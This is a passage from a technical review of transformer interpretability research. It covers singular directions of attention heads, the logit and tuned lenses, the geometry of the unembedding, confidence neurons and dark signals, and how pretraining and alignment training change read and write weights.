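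Elhelo and Geva also studied heads without choosing in advance which relations to look for. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthened by the largest factor and listed the top five outputs for each. They then asked GPT-4o to identify a pattern, with the option to answer that there was none. It identified one in 62% of the 2,224 heads. In a human check, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present 80% of the time.

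The share of heads with a pattern was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers don't yet work in terms of output words. The share may drop in the last layers because the embedding becomes a worse fit for what heads read as depth increases. A method that needs both the embedding and the unembedding would therefore work best in the layers between.

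GPT-4o received inputs and outputs together, in mappings such as "water" to "Water". Giving it the 30 input tokens alone and then the output tokens alone would produce a separate score for each side. MAPS also leaves out the QK matrix, so it shows what a head does with a word but not why the head attends to it.

### When a singular direction matches a feature

All methods that use singular directions assume that these directions match features, the directions the model itself uses to represent something. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when this assumption holds for QK matrices.

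In a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, the features can be observed directly. Trained without attention, the model arranged them in 10 pairs of opposites. An attention head was then added and trained to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the query and another at the key. The trained QK matrix had a single strong pair of directions, one matching each of those two features, and the remaining features had moved to be perpendicular to both. In a larger model with 100 features, the head learned 20 such pairs, and its singular directions matched all of them.

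Franco and colleagues also proved a result about the head's preferred direction. In a head that should respond to a single pair of features, the query direction is proportional to

C⁻¹ a

where a is the query feature and C is the sum of f fᵀ over all features f that can appear at the query. The same formula holds for the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the head's direction is exactly a. If they aren't, it tilts.

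For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has just two features, Christmas at (1, 0) and winter at (0.6, 0.8). A head that should respond only to Christmas gets the direction (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with winter but a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with Christmas. The best direction for detecting a feature is therefore not always the feature's own direction. This could make a read direction look confusing in a token list even when the head responds to a single concept, because the list would also reflect the part that cancels winter. The proof covers only QK matrices, so it doesn't show whether write directions differ from feature directions in a similar way.

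The tilt isn't always large. When Franco and colleagues spread the toy features about as unevenly as those in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features in real models, so the paper tested a prediction instead. If a head attends to a word because of a few features, only a few pairs of singular directions should contribute to the attention score. The test used the task in which the model must work out whether Mary or John receives a drink. In the relevant heads of Pythia-160M, one to four pairs typically accounted for the extra attention to a word. This pattern developed during training, and it disappeared when the directions were rotated randomly with their strengths unchanged. GPT-2 gave similar results. This is solid evidence that heads use a few specific directions, but it doesn't show that each direction has a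 meaning people can name.

The largest contributions in Pythia often came from some of the weakest pairs. Cho and colleagues examined only the three strongest pairs of each matrix, so they may have missed many of the directions that determine where a head attends. Llama and Pythia also rotate their queries and keys according to position, so no single QK matrix describes a head at every distance. Cho and colleagues' formula omits this rotation. Franco and colleagues included it and found that singular directions can still match features, at least in the toy model.

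### Heads that write where later heads read

If one head writes along the direction that a later head reads, the two sides share whatever meaning the direction has. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such connections in GPT-2 small. They started with a score from Elhage and colleagues:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the later head's QK or OV matrix, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The score is high when W₁ writes where W₂ reads. The score was mostly noise for whole matrices, and heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

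Merullo and colleagues could see the connections when they replaced W₁ with one singular pair at a time. In the task with Mary and John, a head in layer 9 copies a name to the output, and several earlier heads keep it from copying the repeated name. In one of these earlier heads, one pair scored five standard deviations above the head's average. In most of the earlier heads, removing the best-connected pair reduced the layer 9 head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. Merullo and colleagues found similar narrow connections through the value side of later heads, but not through the key side.

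They then varied the amount of a single write direction and watched where the later head attended. At one extreme the head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other it avoided the second, whatever the names were. The direction therefore has a clear meaning, roughly "skip the first" or "skip the second", but it refers to a position in the text rather than a word. Projecting it onto the vocabulary would probably give a meaningless list of tokens, as can also happen with the read directions of a QK matrix, even when a causal test shows clearly what the direction does.

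With three such directions, the model can identify items in a longer list. Merullo and colleagues gave it a list of objects, repeated the list with one missing, and asked for the missing one. When they set the three directions by hand according to the position of the correct answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) has since proposed a measure based on the angles between two heads' subspaces. The new measure reproduces the known connections in this task more clearly than the older score. Neither measure requires a dictionary, so both can find a shared direction that nobody has named.

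### Rhymes and a misplaced country

Millidge and Black could not interpret GPT-2's QK matrices by projecting them onto the vocabulary. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had more success using features to study heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, extracted 10 million features from the model's activations. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. They also split the head's output into contributions from pairs of features, one that the head reads and one that it writes.

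In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature stood for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature stood for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side was much simpler, as the head read a line break and made a line break more likely. Both sides can be named under this test, but the OV side works as it would in any head that copies a token, and the rhyme that distinguishes this head appears only in the QK matrix.

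Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The tokens don't explain why, but the features showed that the position of "a" carried information about Zambia. An earlier head had put it there by attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writing Zambian features into the stream. The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also tested 185 sentences that each name a country and list five cities, one of which is in a different country. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

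This example is a problem for activating texts as well as token lists. Someone who collected the words this head attends to would find "a" among them and might dismiss it as noise. Even with features, Luger and colleagues could explain only part of what the head does on ordinary text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another way to divide attention scores among features and measures how much of a score those features leave unexplained.

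A third head helps Claude choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also works on sentiment labels and dialogue. Luger and colleagues found that the key features in these cases are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, although the head's key weights bring them close together. The features all seem to indicate content that the model has marked as relevant. The OV side again just copies that content. A token list for the key side would mix answers, sentiments and speakers, so it would look incoherent even though the head may be doing one thing.

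## Reading predictions from the last layers and the unembedding

Most token lists come from the unembedding, which the model applies only once, after the last layer. How well a list describes a direction in the middle of the network therefore depends on what the remaining layers do to the stream. Researchers have studied this since 2020 by decoding the stream at intermediate layers. Their results help explain why the write directions of late layers so often look meaningful.

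### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger applied GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and named the method the logit lens ("logits" are the raw token scores). It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the stream vector h at one position after some layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding and turn the scores into probabilities.

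The stream after the last layer is h plus everything the remaining layers add. The lens leaves out those additions, so it shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, where the predictions approach the final one fairly steadily. It worked less well for other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, which reveals something about the stream but not what the model is about to predict.

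The lens is also biased, giving some tokens far more probability on average than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two average distributions differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

### What the tuned lens repairs

Belrose and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that later layers add nothing. Suppose the lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "Paris" a score of 1, but the remaining layers lower "the" by 4 on almost every text. The lens predicts "the", even though the stream already contains what the model needs to predict "Paris".

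The layers also don't all use the same directions for the same things. The directions in which the stream varies most drift gradually with depth and often change sharply at the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for both problems with one matrix A and one vector b per layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The vector b represents what later layers add on average, and A maps the layer's directions to those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and fitted A and b so that the lens's probabilities matched the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

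The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better in all the model families tested. A translation fitted to one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. The directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to influence the model's own output disproportionately, which suggests that the lens relies on much the same information as the model. An unreadable token list from an early layer is therefore only weak evidence that the layer contains nothing relevant to the prediction.

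However, the translation is trained to predict the model's output, not to describe what a layer contains. A good translation will give "Obama" even if the layer encodes only that the current word is "Barack" and has not started to predict the next one.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) uses the tuned lens to read what single components write. In its main example, a model has to continue a text about the "best of times" with "worst". With the plain lens, the relevant components are readable only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, an MLP unit in layer 3 already promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite". The layer 3 unit may only be writing something that "worst" tends to follow. The "opposite" result is harder to explain that way, because the text doesn't continue with that word.

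Recent work still suggests that the plain lens is unreliable in early layers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as highly informative for the final third of a network but often gibberish in early layers, where the stream may hold information about position in directions perpendicular to the unembedding. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the plain lens's top tokens in early layers are mostly outside the thousand most common, probably because nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are. The tuned lens mostly gives very common tokens there, which are a sensible guess when little is known about the next word.

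The choice of lens doesn't always matter. In a small exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the plain lens with a tuned one, and the results barely changed. Both lenses can also miss information that the model uses later, because it may never appear as a top token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

### Why late write directions are easy to read

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that language models process text in four overlapping stages. It studies GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

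1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The layers up to about the midpoint build up features of the text, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about the midpoint, the layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction, partly by removing features that are no longer useful.

Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's write vector by the unembedding and looked for token scores with high kurtosis, a sign that the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. They called a neuron a prediction neuron if it mainly raises those tokens' scores, and a suppression neuron if it mainly lowers them. Prediction neurons appear around the model's midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers, which fits Gerstner and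 Schütze's finding that late neurons tend to write in the opposite direction to the one they read.

The logit lens starts to approach the final prediction at about the depth where prediction neurons appear. This supports the third stage less strongly than two independent measurements would, because both rely on the unembedding. An early neuron that promotes a word along directions specific to its layer wouldn't count as a prediction neuron, and its effect wouldn't show up in the logit lens either. Lad and colleagues also cite work in which probes for places and dates improve fastest in the first half of the network. Those layers contain concepts that people can name, but the unembedding is not suited to decoding them.

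A neuron with a clear token list doesn't necessarily determine the prediction alone. Lad and colleagues trained probes on neuron activations to detect whether the next token was "ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons outperformed every single-neuron probe, and sometimes the model itself. Since a neuron's activation depends on what it reads, this also shows that neurons chosen for their write vectors can carry useful information on the read side.

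The write side has an advantage in the last layer because no later layer reads what the final MLP writes. That output can affect the prediction only by changing the token scores directly or by changing the length of the stream vector, which alters the final normalisation. If the output has a meaning, it will usually be visible in the token scores. This would explain why token lists in Manvi and Tajreen's steering test predicted the effect of write directions much better in the last layer than in the early ones.

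A read direction in the last layer has no such constraint. It may respond to a likely next word, or to grammar, position or subject, because the component can still use its write direction to turn that information into token scores. Late write directions should therefore tend to have clearer token lists, even if both sides carry the same amount of meaning. The difference may be small, though, because late read directions can also match output tokens, as many did in GPT-2.

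### The unembedding's own directions

The unembedding matrix reads from the residual stream and, like any other weight matrix, can be decomposed into singular pairs. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) did this for three open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each pair consists of a read direction in the stream and a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. Because the matrix outputs token scores directly, interpreting these patterns doesn't require choosing a separate dictionary.

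For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita took the 20 highest-scoring tokens and calculated the average cosine similarity between their unembedding vectors. An average near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

| Model | Average score | Highest score | Tokens in the highest-scoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.30 | punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" |
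| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.88 | English in pre-1800 spelling, with the long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | 0.64–0.66 | Korean characters |

The score measures geometric closeness, not meaning. The Korean characters share a script but no subject. A GPT-OSS direction with category nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scored only 0.10, and a Gemma direction with adverbs such as "ironically" and "obviously" scored 0.28. The ranking of the three models therefore doesn't show which has the most meaningful unembedding.

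Miyashita also looked at only one end of each singular direction, although the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. This may matter for Gemma, where the tokens listed for the strongest direction also include old spellings. Cancedda (*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, 2024) found that the strongest unembedding direction in Meta's LLaMA 2 mostly reflects how common a token is. If Gemma's does too, the old spellings may be there because that is the end with rare tokens, which would make them poor evidence for Miyashita's conclusion that old books had a dominant influence on the unembedding.

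Strong unembedding directions also affect the token lists of other components. Gemma's two strongest directions have strengths of about 410 and 107. If a neuron's write vector overlaps equally with both, the stronger one contributes nearly four times as much to the token scores. Some of what looks like the neuron's meaning can therefore come from the unembedding. The decomposition shows which groups of tokens have scores that the unembedding can raise together, but not whether any attention head or MLP writes along those directions.

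### How much of the stream a prediction uses

A token list is a better guide to the stream if the stream lies mostly along directions that the unembedding amplifies. Guda (2026) studied this in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* by examining how stream vectors vary around the prediction in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The method removes each stream vector's component along the unembedding vector of the predicted token. It then finds the directions in which the remainder varies most across a set of prompts, removes those, and repeats the search once.

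Guda counted effective dimensions with the participation ratio, where λᵢ is the variance along direction i:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions vary equally, the result is 10. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1.

On 224 prompts with one-token answers, the first group of directions had about 4 effective dimensions and the second about 10.5, averaged over ten instruction-tuned models. The total, including the prediction direction, was below 20 in each model, though their residual streams had 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. Wider models didn't have higher counts. On open-ended story prompts, the first group alone averaged 13.6 effective dimensions and reached 23.4 in one model.

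Guda calls all these directions the prediction interface, but only one of them comes from the unembedding. The others are the directions in which the prompts differ most after the predicted token's direction is removed. Their number depends heavily on the prompts, and the 224 prompts were just 14 questions in 16 versions each. In a later account of the work, Guda reports that the count rose when the set contained more genuinely different items, and cautions that it describes variation across prompts, not what happens within a single run. The figure of fewer than 20 is therefore not a limit on how many directions the unembedding can use.

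The predicted token's direction was also 84–87° from the main directions of variation. Guda interprets this as the model keeping most variation away from its readout. But two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89° apart, so the angle alone doesn't show that training produced this separation.

The causal evidence is stronger. Guda scrambled the first group of directions about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of text generation. This changed the first generated token in 64% of continuations, whereas scrambling 12 random directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average. The first group therefore affects the immediate output, even though its directions are perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding vector.

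Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, used the unembedding more directly, defining a prediction subspace as the 50 directions it amplifies most. They measured the share of the stream's energy (its squared length) that lies in this subspace at each model's middle layer. For comparison, the last column gives the expected share for a random vector, which is 50 divided by the width of the stream.

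| Model | Share in the prediction subspace | Share for a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.163 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.156 | 0.056 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| Dream-7B | 0.010–0.029 | 0.014 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with random weights | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The first four models are ordinary transformers that predict text from left to right. Dream is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes. Its share fell as more of the text was masked. Mamba replaces attention with a running state.

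The four ordinary transformers have similar shares, but the random level depends on the stream's width, so the share is about 13 times that level in Llama-3.1-8B and only about 3 times in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Ruscio and Thompson caution that width, normalisation, training data and architecture all differ between the models, so the low figures for Dream and Mamba can't be attributed to how those models generate text. The measure also counts anything constant in the stream, so a large component that is the same for every text would raise the share without carrying information about any particular text.

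Still, trained left-to-right transformers clearly favor the unembedding's strong directions by the middle layer, which gives vocabulary projection some signal to decode. Ruscio and Thompson trace the matching alignment of the write weights to early pretraining. But about 85% of the stream's energy lies outside the 50 directions, and components can write important information there too.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

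The clearest examples of outputs that matter but don't correspond to readable tokens come from the last layer, where write directions should be easiest to read. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons whose write vectors are unusually long but barely change the token scores. Training normally shrinks weights that serve no purpose, so the length of these vectors suggested that the neurons did something useful.

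GPT-2 small's unembedding almost completely ignores about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, and the neurons write almost exclusively into these. Their output lengthens the stream vector without changing the part the unembedding reads. The final normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the token scores.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 4 and 2, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a neuron doubles the length of the stream vector in this way, the scores fall to 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

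Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average activation, once letting the normalisation's divisor change in response and once holding it constant. Holding the divisor constant did not significantly change the effect on the model's loss for 100 random neurons. For six confidence neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. When a text repeats itself, such neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which reduces the loss when it doesn't.

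They also found neurons that move each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The token list for such a neuron might be a jumble of very common or very rare words, even though the neuron's function is easy to state. For both kinds of neuron, the causal test shows what the neuron does much more clearly than the token list does.

Later work supports this account with qualifications. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features that lie in the directions the unembedding ignores. Removing some of them changed the model's confidence far more than removing random features did, and the effect shrank when the normalisation was held fixed. Removing others had almost no effect, so a feature can write in these directions without helping to set confidence. Neurons that write in these directions may also affect more than confidence. In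 *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), switching off such neurons had a larger effect than switching off random neurons on whether models relied on the prompt or on remembered facts.

### Signals outside the readout

Cancedda looked at a wider set of directions, the 5% that LLaMA 2's unembedding amplifies least, and called signals along them "dark". He projected both read and write weights onto these directions and found components well suited to reading from or writing to them. Vocabulary projection is therefore likely to miss what these components read or write.

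The clearest dark signal lets attention heads do nothing when no earlier token is relevant. A head's attention weights must still add up to one, so heads tend to attend to the special token at the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA 2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0) writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at that position. This vector attracts the surplus attention, and the last few layers erase it before the model makes its prediction there.

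Cancedda removed about 10% of the directions after layer 3 and asked the model to continue a text about watching grizzly bears. When he removed dark signals, the output broke down into fragments such as "the GS, the E". When he removed other directions instead, the model wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzly bears. He then swapped dark signals between different texts while leaving the start token unchanged. This did far less damage, so he concluded that the main purpose of dark signals is to support attention sinks.

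Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* that dark signals at other positions matter too. They gave models passages containing a false fact and checked whether the models preferred the passage's answer to the true one. They then shuffled the dark parts of the stream between positions in four layers, leaving the start token unchanged. As a control, they shuffled enough directions of middling strength to damage ordinary text prediction by the same amount.

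| Model and task | Unchanged | Dark directions shuffled | Control directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answers from the passage | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities from memory | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers from the passage | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities from memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, the dark directions clearly help the model use the passage but have little to do with recalling facts. Llama shows the same pattern, but the effect is much smaller. Strengthening the dark part of the stream also made both models follow the passage more often, at least for moderate changes. Kuleshova and colleagues don't separate the components that write these signals from those that read them, so the result doesn't show which side carries more decodable meaning.

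Even the unembedding's weakest directions affect the model's predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the residual stream after the last layer in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, so no later component could have caused the effect. Changes along the weakest 5% of directions moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

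This is possible because most tokens are implausible in any given context. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" equal probability. Raising the score for "cup" by 0.2 and lowering the score for "glass" by 0.2 changes the odds to about 60 to 40. The same change to two implausible tokens has almost no effect on the prediction. Xu found that the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between a model's two leading candidates.

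The effect varies a lot between texts. The weakest directions changed the prediction more than random ones in only 47–68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu didn't test GPT-2, where the directions used by the confidence neurons have strengths so close to zero that they probably can't separate words. In the models Xu did test, a token list could easily miss what a weak direction does. The list ranks the whole vocabulary without regard to which words are plausible, so it might look meaningless even when the direction determines whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass".

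## Where training changes read weights and write weights

The prediction subspace comes from a study by Ruscio and Thompson of how training changes weights. They compared models before and after alignment, the later and much shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to see which directions of the residual stream the changes favor. They found a difference between read and write weights, which they explain starting from the formula for a gradient.

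### Two vectors in every update

Training adjusts a weight matrix W by subtracting a small multiple of its gradient, which records how much the loss (the model's prediction error) would change with each entry of W. Suppose W receives the vector a at a token and outputs z = W a. Let δ be the direction in which a change to z would increase the loss fastest. This is the error signal that comes back from the later layers. By the chain rule, the gradient of W over a text of n tokens is

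δ₁ a₁ᵀ + δ₂ a₂ᵀ + … + δₙ aₙᵀ

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) had already derived this sum in *Backward Lens*. They concluded that a text of n tokens can change a matrix in at most n independent directions.

Each product pairs an activation with an error signal, and the residual stream supplies a different one of the two on each side:

- A read matrix receives the stream, so a is a stream vector and δ belongs to the inside of the component. Every change to what the matrix reads is a weighted sum of stream vectors.
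- A write matrix outputs to the stream, so δ is a vector in the stream and a belongs to the inside of the component. Every change to what the matrix writes is a weighted sum of error signals.

The France and Paris example shows both. The head read r = (0, 1, 0) from the word "France" and wrote w = (1, 0, 0), which gave Paris a score of 1, Rome 0.8 and France 0. As probabilities, these are 46%, 37% and 17%. If the correct next word is "Paris", each token's error is its probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. The errors are therefore −0.54 for Paris, 0.37 for Rome and 0.17 for France. If we ignore the final normalisation, multiplying each error by the token's unembedding vector and adding the results gives δ = (−0.24, 0, 0.39).

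Training subtracts the gradient, so the write direction w moves along (0.24, 0, −0.39), which raises the score of Paris and lowers the score of France. The read direction r moves along (0, 1, 0), the stream vector at "France". The change in r therefore matches the embedding of the word the head read, while the change in w mostly reflects the unembedding vectors of the words the model should and shouldn't have predicted.

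In a deep model, the statement about read weights holds exactly at every layer. The statement about write weights is also exact, but the error signal is purely a sum of unembedding vectors only at the last layer. At earlier layers, it also includes signals that have passed back through other components. Katz and colleagues point out that the residual stream still carries the original error signal directly back to every earlier layer, so that signal remains part of the mixture.

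A model's stream tends to vary along the same few directions whatever the training objective, so Ruscio and Thompson predict that updates to read weights will favor those directions under any objective. They predict that updates to write weights will favor the prediction subspace only when the error signals do.

### Measuring where a change lies

To test the prediction, they use the relative subspace fraction, or RSF. Let ΔW be the weights after training minus the weights before, and let Π be the matrix that projects a stream vector onto a chosen set of 50 directions. For a read matrix,

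RSF = ‖ΔW Π‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For a write matrix, the stream is on the output side, so the numerator is ‖Π ΔW‖² instead.

A random change to a model with d stream dimensions would have an average RSF of 50/d. Dividing a change's RSF by this average gives a score on which 1 means chance. A score above 1 can still mean that only a small share of the change lies in the 50 directions. With 4,096 dimensions, chance is 1.2%, so a score of 2 means a share of 2.4%.

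Ruscio and Thompson scored each update, whether to read or write weights, against the prediction subspace and the main input directions, which are the 50 directions along which a layer's stream varies most on Wikipedia text. Neither score measures whether a person could name what an update represents.

### Fourteen aligned models

The main comparison covers 14 aligned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, built from seven base models in the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. Their developers aligned them using supervised tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), or a method that does both at once (ORPO).

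| Weights | Score in the main input directions | Score in the prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key (read) | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value, MLP gate and MLP input (read) | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Attention output and MLP output (write) | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The middle row comes from the study's first version and covers slightly fewer models. The main result is the query and key updates' score of 2.08, which shows that they clearly favor the directions in which the stream varies most. In the prediction subspace, the query and key updates and the write updates both score 1.10, which is close to random, so neither side has an advantage on the measure closest to vocabulary projection.

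The middle row makes it hard to describe this as a difference between reading and writing. Value, gate and MLP input weights read directly from the stream, so the derivation applies to them as well as to query and key weights. Yet their updates score only slightly higher than the write updates. The first version calls these weights "internal" and attributes their lower score to the matrices between them and the stream on the output side. But those matrices affect the error signal δ, while the main input directions enter the gradient through a. The matrices could still affect the score indirectly, by changing which tokens count most in the sum, but that would need a separate test. In these results, the clearest contrast is between query and key weights and all the others.

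Query and key scores in the main input directions also vary widely around the average, from 1.22 to 3.14. In the ORPO versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the write updates score slightly higher than the query and key updates (1.39 against 1.33, and 1.25 against 1.22). The 14 comparisons aren't fully independent, because the preference-tuned versions of two models start from their supervised versions. The supervised stage accounts for most of the total change, so each pair gives nearly identical scores. Measured from the supervised version, preference tuning alone gives query and key scores of 2.08 and 2.67 and write scores of 1.66 and 1.70. The query and key updates still score higher, but the write updates are more concentrated than they are in the total change.

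The size of the effect depends on how one finds the main input directions. When conversations replaced Wikipedia text, the query and key score rose from 3.36 to 4.21 for Llama-3-8B and from 2.22 to 3.26 for Mistral-7B. The first version also reports two scores for Mistral's instruction-tuned model, 2.59 in one analysis and 1.77 in another. All these scores are above 1, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but the difference between an average of 2.08 and one of 1.8 should carry little weight.

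### The stage of training or the objective?

In *Where Pretraining writes and Alignment reads* (May 2026), Ruscio and Thompson argued that pretraining organises the write weights around the unembedding because next-token prediction gives a sharp error signal at every token. Alignment objectives, they argued, lack a comparably sharp signal and mostly change the read weights.

This explanation had a weakness from the start, because supervised tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining. Both raise the probability of the correct next token, but supervised tuning does so on example answers instead of general text. If the loss determined where the weights change, supervised tuning should change them in the same places as pretraining.

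In the October 2026 revision, Ruscio and Thompson compared continued pretraining, supervised tuning and preference tuning, all starting from the same checkpoint of Pythia-410M, a small open model. In all three, query and key updates were concentrated in the main input directions, while write updates were close to random relative to the prediction subspace. They therefore attribute the pattern to the stage of training rather than the objective. Late pretraining changes the weights in much the same way as alignment does, so "alignment reads" was a misleading summary.

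The controlled runs are better evidence than the 14 comparisons because they hold the starting weights fixed. But they involve one small model, and none of them uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method developers now use heavily to train reasoning.

E5-Mistral-7B also fits neither version well. This model turns a text into a single vector for search. Its developers made it from Mistral-7B by contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. Its write updates scored 1.71 in the prediction subspace, compared with 1.07 to 1.10 for three other contrastively trained models. Its query and key updates scored only 1.28 in the main input directions, lower than its write updates, which is the reverse of the usual order.

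The first version attributed the 1.71 to the wrong answers used in E5-Mistral's training, which were deliberately hard to tell from the right ones and so gave a sharper signal. That doesn't explain why the signal would point towards the unembedding's main directions, since contrastive training compares vectors and doesn't need token scores. Pretraining may have already put the final stream vectors partly in the prediction subspace, in which case an error signal made from them would lie partly there too. But the same should apply to GTE-Qwen2, another search model built from a text predictor, and its write updates scored only 1.10. It's hard to say more from a single exception.

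### Why the concentration is so weak

A score of 2 suggests that read updates are far less concentrated than one might expect if they are sums of stream vectors. In six aligned models, at a layer two thirds of the way up, the 50 main directions accounted for 43–61% of the stream's variance but only 1.6–4.0% of the change to the query weights. By a direction-by-direction measure, these directions received only 5–16% as much of the update as they would have if it had followed the stream's variance.

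Ruscio and Thompson first attributed the shortfall to alignment, which they thought introduced new behaviour by pushing against the stream's dominant patterns. In the revised version, they attribute it to the optimiser. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient of the read weights follows the stream's variance, but Adam, the optimiser they studied, roughly halves the concentration.

Adam has this effect because it divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 3 and 1. The first accounts for 90% of the squared size of the raw gradient (9 out of 10), but only 50% of the squared size of the update, because Adam gives both weights equal steps. The effect on the stream's main directions is less complete than in this example because they are spread over many coordinates.

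Ruscio and Thompson also checked whether cancellation between gradients from different tokens explains the pattern. The cancellation makes the total update smaller but doesn't change its direction much.

A halving is smaller than the 6- to 20-fold shortfall in the larger models, so the optimiser might not be the whole explanation, though the two figures come from different models and measures and may not conflict. Still, much of the weak concentration, which first seemed to reflect what alignment teaches a model, may be a side effect of how the optimiser scales its steps.

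### When the write weights acquire their alignment

The write weights of a finished model do favor the prediction subspace somewhat, so training must have produced that alignment at some point. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, which show when. The middle column below gives the alignment between the write weights and the prediction subspace at each step. It uses the complete write weights, not their change since the previous step. The last column compares each step's prediction subspace with the one near the start of training, where 1 means identical.

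| Training step | Write weights' score in the prediction subspace | Similarity to the initial prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 2.08 | 0.14 |
| 16,000 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| 64,000 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| 143,000 | 1.30 | 0.14 |

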